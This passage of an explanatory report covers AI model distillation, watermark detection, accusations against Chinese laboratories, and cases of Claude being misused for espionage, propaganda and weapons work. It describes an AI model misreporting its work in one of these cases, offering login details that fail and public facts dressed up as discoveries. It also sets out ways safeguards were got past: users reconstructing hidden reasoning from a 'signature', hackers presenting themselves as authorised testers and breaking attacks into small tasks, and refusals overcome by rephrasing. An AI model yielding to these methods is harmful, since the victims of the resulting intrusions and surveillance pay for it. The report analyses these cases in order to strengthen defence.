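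Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove more of the network at once instead of banning accounts one at a time. However, a distiller may keep collecting answers during the investigation. The company evidently doesn't always wait, since Xu reports that it banned some accounts less than two hours after they began distilling. It can also act without knowing who is behind an account, by demanding proof of identity and banning anyone who fails to provide it.

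Blaming a government takes even more evidence. The US agencies wrote that the Chinese companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction, and that awareness is a much weaker claim than sponsorship.

### Traces in the finished copy

If the developer doesn't detect the misuse while the questions are arriving, it may still find evidence in a model trained on the answers. One method is to watermark the answers. At many points in a sentence, a model could choose any of several words that are about equally good. A secret key divides these words into favoured and unfavoured groups, and software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the favoured words.

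For example, suppose that favoured words make up half of any ordinary text. A 10,000-word text would then contain about 5,000 of them, give or take 50. A text with 5,300 would be six times that variation above the average, which would happen by chance about once in a billion texts. (These figures are illustrative too, and real schemes are more complicated.) A student model that learns from enough watermarked text can pick up the same preference for these words. Researchers call a watermark that carries over this way "radioactive".

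In *TextSeal* (2026), researchers had a teacher model solve problems under three watermarking schemes and once without a watermark. They removed the problems that the student model could already solve, trained students on the teacher's solutions to the rest, and checked whether each student's next-word predictions leaned towards words favoured by the watermark key. The students improved by 10 to 15 per cent on a set of school maths problems, and the watermark made no significant difference to the improvement. A watermark of this kind therefore leaves evidence that a model's abilities were copied, but doesn't prevent the copying.

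The *TextSeal* test works on open models, whose word-by-word predictions an investigator can inspect. *Watermark Basins* (2026) covers the harder case of a suspected copy that outsiders can only query. In its experiments, students trained on the marked answers of a model almost five times their size again learned as much as one trained on unmarked answers.

A distiller can leave such evidence without copying any text. OpenAI's ban covers using its models only to score another model's answers, and *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that numerical scores can carry a mark into the model trained on them. The mark affects the form of that model's answers and its choice of solution method. It was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

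A usable test must also avoid flagging models that were not trained on marked text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines this requirement formally. For a small number ε, the test should detect the mark with probability at least 1 − ε in a student model trained on marked text, and with probability at most ε in one that was not. The base-rate problem applies here too, because a developer that tests 1,000 unrelated models with ε at 1 per cent should expect up to about ten false accusations.

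Researchers usually know which student they are testing, but a developer doesn't know which model a distiller will train, or on which answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) allows for this by using a third model as a stand-in for the unknown student. The researchers trained students from the stand-in's family and from a different family, then tested them on questions related to the training data but distinct from it.

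Some marks resemble ordinary behaviour. *Asking Back* (2026) places the mark in how a model converses with the user. The researchers trained students from three model families, starting with models that had no training as assistants, because ordinary assistants may already have similar habits. A real suspect will usually be an assistant, so a developer would have to distinguish copied habits from ones the model already had, a problem the experiment avoided. On one of the looser measures, a student showed the behaviour in 32.0 per cent of cases, compared with 17.8 per cent for the teacher, so the frequency of a habit is a poor guide to how much a student copied.

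Most tests for distillation need a watermark that the developer planted in advance, as *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) observes. Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026. Answers that distillers collected before a developer began watermarking its text can't contain the watermark.

For those older answers, investigators can look for inherited quirks. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version has become much more likely to write like one particular teacher, that teacher is the most likely source. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that needs only the suspected student's parameters and can also choose the most likely teacher from a list. If the true teacher is not on the list, the test could pick the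 wrong one.

Even a correct match doesn't prove that the laboratory that made the student model broke a contract. Model outputs are all over the public web, so a laboratory that trains on web pages will collect some of them. It may also have trained on the outputs of another model that had learned from Claude. The first of the two studies of inherited quirks includes this caveat, since its candidate teachers may have distilled each other. The laboratory may also have bought the text. According to Anthropic, proxy resellers often save their customers' exchanges, which laboratories then buy. A watermark shows only that a model's outputs reached the training data. A developer could connect the copy to suspicious accounts by giving them a separate watermark, but it would have to suspect them first.

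### Blind spots

Distillers can spread their requests across several services, so each company may see only a modest amount of ordinary-looking traffic. Anthropic says proxy networks spread traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. On Amazon's Bedrock, as described earlier, Anthropic normally can't read the exchanges. The US agencies add that aggregators, services that offer many developers' models through one connection, automatically obscure information about the user.

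Some customers have zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep their exchanges. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this, but it also means that investigators who become suspicious in June can't read what the customer asked in May. Anthropic found state-linked researchers abusing such arrangements, and has concluded that it needs to retain some data to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities safely.

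Stolen credentials create a different problem, because the traffic comes from an account that belongs to an established business. When a laboratory buys saved conversations from a reseller, there may be no distillation traffic to find, since real people asked every question for their own purposes.

Relays combine several of these difficulties. Khilar calculates that the accounts in one relay Anthropic reported averaged only about six requests each per day. Khilar also proves that if a relay's requests follow the same statistical pattern as those of ordinary users, nobody can separate the two from the questions alone without also flagging ordinary users. Real relays may not match that pattern exactly. A relay that puts several people's conversations into a single account might look disjointed, but Khilar did not test this.

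### The privacy cost

A developer has to analyse every user's traffic to find a few thousand violators. Khilar warns that pooling all users' questions can itself leak information about those users. Timing analysis is less intrusive because it can work without the text, but investigators eventually have to read some exchanges to find out what a group of accounts is doing.

Anthropic's report indicates how much developers learn. The company searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the relayed traffic it found names, email addresses, company data and passwords, some of it from people who had never knowingly used Claude. Anthropic blames the laboratories that forwarded the data and says their conduct was probably inconsistent with privacy law. That seems fair on the facts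 it gives, but a foreign company's investigators still saw those people's information.

Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so a question that a scientist in an unsupported country types into a chatbot could contribute to a report for a foreign government. Someone who deliberately evades a regional restriction takes that risk knowingly, unlike an unwitting customer of a relay.

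### Sharing warnings with rivals

Because distillers use several developers' models, each developer holds only part of the evidence. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and the US agencies want model developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare their records. The White House also plans to pass intelligence to American AI companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026), which reports on an April 2026 memorandum. But the agencies' advisory doesn't specify who should organise the exchange between companies or, as SecureWorld notes, what legal protection those companies would have.

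Developers that share information about suspected violators might want some protection from antitrust law. In the United States, a company can generally choose its own customers, but an agreement between competitors to refuse one can be illegal. For example, a start-up in Hanoi might test three American models from ten accounts. One developer could mistake the tests for distillation and send the start-up's details to the other two, which might then block it without investigating. The start-up would lose all three suppliers because of one error, even though two of them could have competed for its business. The companies would face less legal risk if they exchanged technical clues, such as a suspicious IP address or a repeated prompt, and each decided for itself whether to block the user.

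CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" for a cybersecurity purpose, if they follow the Act's requirements. The Act also includes an antitrust exemption for private companies that exchange these indicators with each other. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so companies that rely on it need to check that it is still in force.

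The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat poses a bigger difficulty, because it excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service or licence. Opening accounts with stolen cards or using another firm's API keys goes beyond such a violation, but paying for an ordinary subscription and training a model on the answers may not. A developer that warns its rivals about a customer who did only that can't count on the Act's protection.

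## What have the distillation cases shown?

By September 2026, American companies and government agencies had accused eight Chinese companies by name of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic alone reported 16 million exchanges in February and about 190 million more in September. Nearly everything outsiders know about these cases comes from the accusers. Some of their claims are specific enough to check against each other and against public release dates, and not all of them are consistent.

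### OpenAI, Google and the first suspicions

The dispute became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. According to a timeline on DEV Community, a self-publishing site for programmers, OpenAI and Microsoft then investigated whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT's answers. Users had noticed that R1 sometimes behaved like ChatGPT, which was a reason to investigate but weak evidence of a breach, since R1 could have picked up the resemblance from web pages. DeepSeek said it had not distilled. The blogger TheZvi later wrote in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that this claim "now seems questionable".

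OpenAI made a more specific accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the same timeline, it alleged that DeepSeek had accessed OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and had used software to collect the answers, in violation of OpenAI's terms.

Google has also published an account of a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract a model's reasoning, but didn't name who was responsible. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours strong action, cites this account and quotes OpenAI's description of Chinese distillation as a "maturing ecosystem". Three competing developers have therefore reported similar behaviour, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the problem but doesn't confirm its figures for any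 particular laboratory.

### Anthropic's first three accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, the three laboratories it accused. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Anthropic based the attributions on technical traces and, in some cases, on other companies' observations.

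The laboratories apparently wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek had it grade answers against a marking scheme, so that it could use the grades as rewards in training its own model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from such subjects. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis and agents that operate a computer.

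Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The speed of the switch suggests that MiniMax valued Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how much they eventually contributed.

Anthropic responded by improving its detection and tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the programmes that fraudsters had most often exploited. It also argued that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and is therefore not proof that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls and may be right about them, but its support gave it a reason to present distillation as important.

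The US government soon made the same accusation. In April 2026 Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies Anthropic had named.

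### The letter about Alibaba

In a June 2026 letter to US senators, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story based on the letter, reported that Anthropic considered this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026).

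Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common technique across the industry. An expert in the article also complained that Anthropic uses litigation to protect a monopoly, although the document in question was a letter to politicians. Less than three months after the article, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

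### Seven laboratories in September

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the fullest account so far, covering distillation by seven laboratories since the February disclosure. Totals can differ because Anthropic describes the seven under six headings and gives exchange counts for only five. The counts also cover very different lengths of time, so the table adds a rough daily average. For that average, the two May-to-July counts are assumed to span all three months.

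| Laboratory | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
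| SenseTime | no count | | |
| MiniMax | no count | | |

DeepSeek ranks a distant third by total but second by daily average, where it is well ahead of Moonshot. However, a laboratory's daily average might be lower over three months than over its busiest two weeks.

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. If the June figure was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Otherwise, Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

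The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The June figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day. Anthropic reports that at its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 each. The September report does not explain the difference. The operators may have used fewer accounts much more heavily, or Anthropic may have counted accounts differently. It is also unclear whether Alibaba's total includes the requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi that some of its accounts carried.

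According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. It then used the results to train three versions of Qwen. It also had Claude help with Alibaba's AI research, including work on model architecture and on the environments in which models learn by trial and error. Using Claude for research isn't distillation, but it would still have broken Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

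Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek selected customers who used certain coding tools and relayed some of their requests.

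Both companies also found a way round a safeguard on Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a "signature" instead of its full reasoning. The signature is a reference that lets Anthropic's computers look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. A distiller could save the signature, open a new conversation and get Claude to turn it back into the full text. Sokhansanj had objected to the word "theft", but he conceded in July that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, which he saw no evidence of. Anthropic now alleges that they did, which weakens his objection.

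Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to have it tidied up for training. It rotated through 273 accounts over ten days in June. Before releasing a new model, it also tried to extract the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says it saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

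Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its own model and replayed them through Claude to produce better training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the model free for a while to collect material. Its evidence is mostly timing, since most of the traffic to Claude began as the free period was ending. This is a guess about motive, because companies offer free trials for many reasons.

In the remaining two cases, the companies are suspected of collecting other people's conversations with AI models. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up a proxy reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations. That is plausible, but a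 reseller might also offer only American models because those are the ones its customers can't buy directly.

In response, Anthropic banned accounts and changed how Claude presents its reasoning. When it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in their joint advisory. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not in the advisory.

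The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic, writing that distillation is "not a supplement" to these companies' work but "the critical core of it". They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that it had excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

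Much of the advisory lists the American models that each company distilled. These lists are the easiest part to check, and the one for DeepSeek contains a serious error. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released V3 by December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. Yet the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025 according to the technical blogger syhya (2025), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the programmer Willison dates to 29 September that year. DeepSeek can't have used either model to train V3 or R1, because both were released months later.

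The agencies may have meant to include later versions of the two models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and further versions of V3 later that year, and it could have used GPT-5 for the later V3 versions. But it couldn't have done so by "mid-2025", so the dates are still wrong. Most likely, someone combined evidence from a longer period and attributed it to DeepSeek's two most famous models. If so, the advisory offers no good evidence that American models released after early 2025 contributed to the original R1.

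The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have trained on this model's answers without opening an account or breaking OpenAI's terms of service. The agencies listed it alongside closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus, which mixed permitted conduct with conduct that the developers forbid. The list also includes one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana".

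Anthropic's September report also doesn't support the advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Kratsios had made a similar claim in July, when he said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable while evading detection. Anthropic writes that Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Claude Opus and doesn't mention Fable in that case. It says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only case in which it discusses Fable is Zhipu's failed attempt. The government may have information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

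None of this clears the companies. Intelligence agencies may have good evidence and summarise it badly, and the advisory's description of proxies and shared subscriptions matches what the developers reported. But readers can't inspect the evidence, so they have to judge the agencies' care by the parts of the advisory they can check, several of which are careless. The agencies may also have relied partly on what the developers told them. It would be unwise to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of Anthropic's accusations, or to rely on one of its model lists to show what a particular laboratory did.

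One of the agencies' recommendations is that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing.

### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. None of the six in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September figures. Their silence isn't an admission, because with American officials threatening sanctions, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing whether or not the accusation was true.

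The Chinese government has answered in general terms. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique. The point about neutrality is a fair reply to the claim that distillation is itself theft, but it doesn't address the fake accounts, the stolen credentials or the customers whose requests went secretly to an American company.

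Elon Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another is more useful to the Chinese side, because he heads an American competitor. It suggests that developers' bans on using their models to train others are widely ignored, and that the outrage at the Chinese laboratories is selective. But Musk gave no figures, and he wasn't describing thousands of accounts in false names. If his testimony is accurate, the Chinese laboratories' conduct is unusual mainly for its scale and deception.

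Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Washington should punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because every AI laboratory uses it.

### How much did distillation contribute?

The agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation must be the core of Chinese AI development. That inference is weak, because scale shows only how much the laboratories wanted the answers or how cheaply they could get them. Somebody using stolen cards and other people's API keys may collect far more than they need.

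CNAS makes a better version of the argument. It reasons that these are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, so it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to put so much effort into something with little benefit. This suggests that distillation helps, but it could be worth the effort even if it is only a supplement.

Sokhansanj used Anthropic's own numbers to argue against the idea that distillation drove progress. If it had, one might expect the companies with more exchanges to have stronger models. But DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges in the February report than Moonshot or MiniMax, and its models were among China's strongest. Sokhansanj did not claim that this settled the matter, and called for the US government's AI testing centre to study it.

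Anthropic's September figures weaken the argument considerably. They put DeepSeek at 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, about 80 times the February total. DeepSeek no longer looks like a laboratory that barely distils, although the new figures can't explain the success of models it released before July 2026. The February count also covered only traffic that Anthropic had detected on its own model, while OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of using its models too.

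Even DeepSeek's relatively small number of exchanges, 150,000, may not have been negligible. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. CNAS compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good solutions. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, equivalent to between a fifth and three-fifths of that fine-tuning data.

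The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, since nobody has shown that those exchanges were used to train R1. Many were probably also shorter than average, if Claude was only giving a grade. They would be a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it first trained V3. So distilled data could be a very small part of a model's total training data and still be a large part of the data used to train its reasoning.

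Much of the disagreement is about what happens after fine-tuning, when a laboratory usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards it for success. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks that frontier models' outputs give a new model an excellent start in reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change DeepSeek made at the reinforcement learning stage, and describes the work on large groups of cooperating agents as Moonshot's own invention.

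Anthropic's cases complicate this division. A laboratory can use Claude to grade its model's attempts, which brings the American model into reinforcement learning as well. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi allegedly did this. A simple program can check a sum with one right answer, but, as CNAS points out, a task like rewriting a large program in another language needs a very capable grader. Distillation may therefore matter more as laboratories train on longer, messier tasks, and evidence about R1 may have little bearing on the models of 2026.

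CNAS uses Lambert's token estimate to argue that the campaigns matter, but Lambert is more cautious about the concept of distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he says that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written. Laboratories everywhere do this, often with their own models. On this view, a Chinese laboratory that lost access to Claude would lose a good source of synthetic data but would still know how to make its own.

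Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, and that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right, filtering out sensitive questions would not be enough to prevent the harm. But Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and its report summarises these results in a few sentences without describing the experiments.

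CNAS offers some less direct evidence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has fewer firms selling expert-written training data than the United States, so its laboratories may depend on distillation to fill the gap. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* questions that kind of reasoning, arguing that the data business is easy to enter, so Chinese suppliers would appear if laboratories needed them.

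A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS concedes that no outsider has what the test requires, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores can't replace this test. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, but one would expect this pattern whether Chinese companies had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or had simply put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

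Most of the sceptics still expect losing access to hurt Chinese laboratories. Fedasiuk thinks stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress without ending it. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, because large technology companies have valuable data from their own products. On present evidence, this seems more likely than the agencies' view. Distillation probably saved several Chinese laboratories time and money, perhaps a lot of both, but nobody has shown that it was the core of their work.

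The laboratories may also need American models less than they did. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so laboratories no longer need to use Claude's or GPT's API. CNAS is far more worried about distillation than Lambert is, but it likewise says that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them freely from that developer's model. Anthropic could not stop a laboratory from doing this by closing its account, because the laboratory would not need one.

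## What have the cases of hacking, propaganda and military use shown?

Foreign laboratories break the terms to collect a model's answers for distillation, while other foreign users do so to have the model carry out tasks such as reading a ministry's stolen email or filling a fake news site. The people these tasks harm usually have no contract with the developer, and closing an account can't undo the harm.

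Developers describe such cases in threat reports. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations and six weapons cases. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-language operators were trying to develop malware. The selection below includes that case and others that Anthropic reported, and the identifications are the companies' own.

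| Actor and place | Use | How the developer found it | Response | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state group | Espionage against about 30 organisations | Sustained activity triggered detection | Bans; warnings to victims and authorities | A handful of break-ins |
| Suspected Russian state spies | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and Europe | Not stated | Disruption; published indicators | Hundreds of gigabytes stolen |
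| Korean-language operators | Malware and phishing | OpenAI's own casework | Bans | Unclear |
| Russian-speaking media coordinator, Central African Republic | Pro-Russian radio and news | Tip from an investigative group | Removal of the account | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |
| Advertising agency, France | About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic's own investigation | Bans; list of sample sites | 8,913 articles, little audience |
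| Political operator, Kenya | Posts posing as public opinion | Tip from OpenAI | Removal of the account | No real audience |
| Consultant, Mali | National phone surveillance | Not stated | Ban | Platform still runs |
| Weapons cell, northern Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | Anthropic's own investigation | Bans; information to partners | Failed test; offline tools remain |

### The campaign attributed to China

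In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It doesn't give the evidence for this attribution, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's judgment.

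The hackers used Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. Claude's training should make it refuse to attack a network without its owner's permission, so the hackers posed as employees of security firms carrying out authorised tests, which Anthropic's rules allow. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked ordinary on their own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target and preparing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims.

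Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its volume. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the hackers operated before the company noticed.

The bans ended the group's use of those accounts. However, Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had already handed other teams access to victims' networks, and closing a Claude account does not cut off that access. The warnings probably helped the victims more than the bans did, since only the victims could lock the intruders out.

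### Espionage against Ukraine

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group that had automated even more of its work. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage. A Microsoft report on one of the group's methods, published earlier, in July 2026, supports Anthropic's account of what happened, though not necessarily of who did it.

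The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products could recognise its malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attackers have to build a replacement, but this group used AI agents to do that work.

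Much of the harm came before the bans. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations, a drone manufacturer's complete software kit for a vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic gives no date for the start of the operation or for its intervention.

Losing Claude would have stopped the group from rebuilding quickly, at least until it connected another model. It wouldn't have brought back the data or cleaned the victims' devices. The group had also scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access automatically, and these may have kept running if they didn't depend on Claude.

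### Military research

Three of the weapons cases came from China. In one, the user built about 16 software modules to decide which of an opponent's radars and missile sites to jam first, then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data and flagged content linked this user to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, whose institutes were also involved in the ChatBIT case.

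Another user had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic thinks the user worked with a Chinese defence manufacturer but couldn't identify which one. The third user prepared briefings on American microwave weapons from public sources.

It is hard to say how much Claude added. Anthropic says the people developing weapons software already had the relevant expertise and hardware, which suggests the model mostly saved them time. That can still matter to a small team. In Yemen, a cell developing guided rockets used several copies of Claude like junior engineers, with one writing code and another checking it. The cell test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours it asked Claude why.

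Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni cell produced a working weapon, so the bans may have come before the worst of the harm. But the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline, and Anthropic can do little about them except refuse to improve them.

### Propaganda and surveillance

Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on a single platform, to six. It rated eight of its nine cases, placing one in Category Four, three in Category Three, three in Category Two and one in Category One. The French agency's network published articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but most of the articles Anthropic found drew little response from real people.

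The Category Four case was in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking user prepared material for a radio station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic's removal of the account made the scripts more laborious to write, but the station had listeners before anyone there used Claude, and it still has a transmitter.

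Several operators worked from countries that rarely come up in debates about regional restrictions. Anthropic traced the fake news sites to LKM Company in France, and a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri in Istanbul. Its report includes no reply from either company. Blocking Chinese and Russian customers would not have stopped these operators, so Anthropic had to rely on its list of forbidden uses.

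Sometimes the user is working for their own government, which makes local prosecution unlikely. The Malian consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service, and designed it to bypass a legal requirement for court orders. Anthropic's ban, which may be the only penalty the consultant faces, stopped further engineering work with that account, but the intelligence service runs the finished system on its own computers with its own language model.

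Claude's refusals were uneven. In a case linked to Chinese local security bodies, Claude first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for official "control". Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from a malware developer in Iran, but it was less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

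### How late the bans came

Anthropic rarely gives both the start of an operation and the date of the ban. A few durations are known or can be worked out:

- A French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.
- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks.
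- Freelancers in Russia began work on a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026. Since the report covers bans only up to August, they had at most three and a half months.
- A former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers interventions from December onwards, so the ban seems to have come at least two months after the vote.

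Data thieves can need far less than three weeks. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a developer had banned them the next morning, it would have acted quickly by ordinary standards but too late to protect that victim, though the ban might have protected the next one.

Banning an account can prevent more of the harm when the misuse unfolds slowly. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a tool to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no evidence that the later stages of the scheme had reached real targets. Employment fraud also pays out over time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had banned suspected North Korean accounts that wrote false résumés and cover letters, and that Claude had helped North Koreans pass coding tests and do the work once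 hired. Fraudsters who depend on a model to keep a job could lose their income if the developer cuts them off, even months after they were hired.

### Warnings, referrals and published clues

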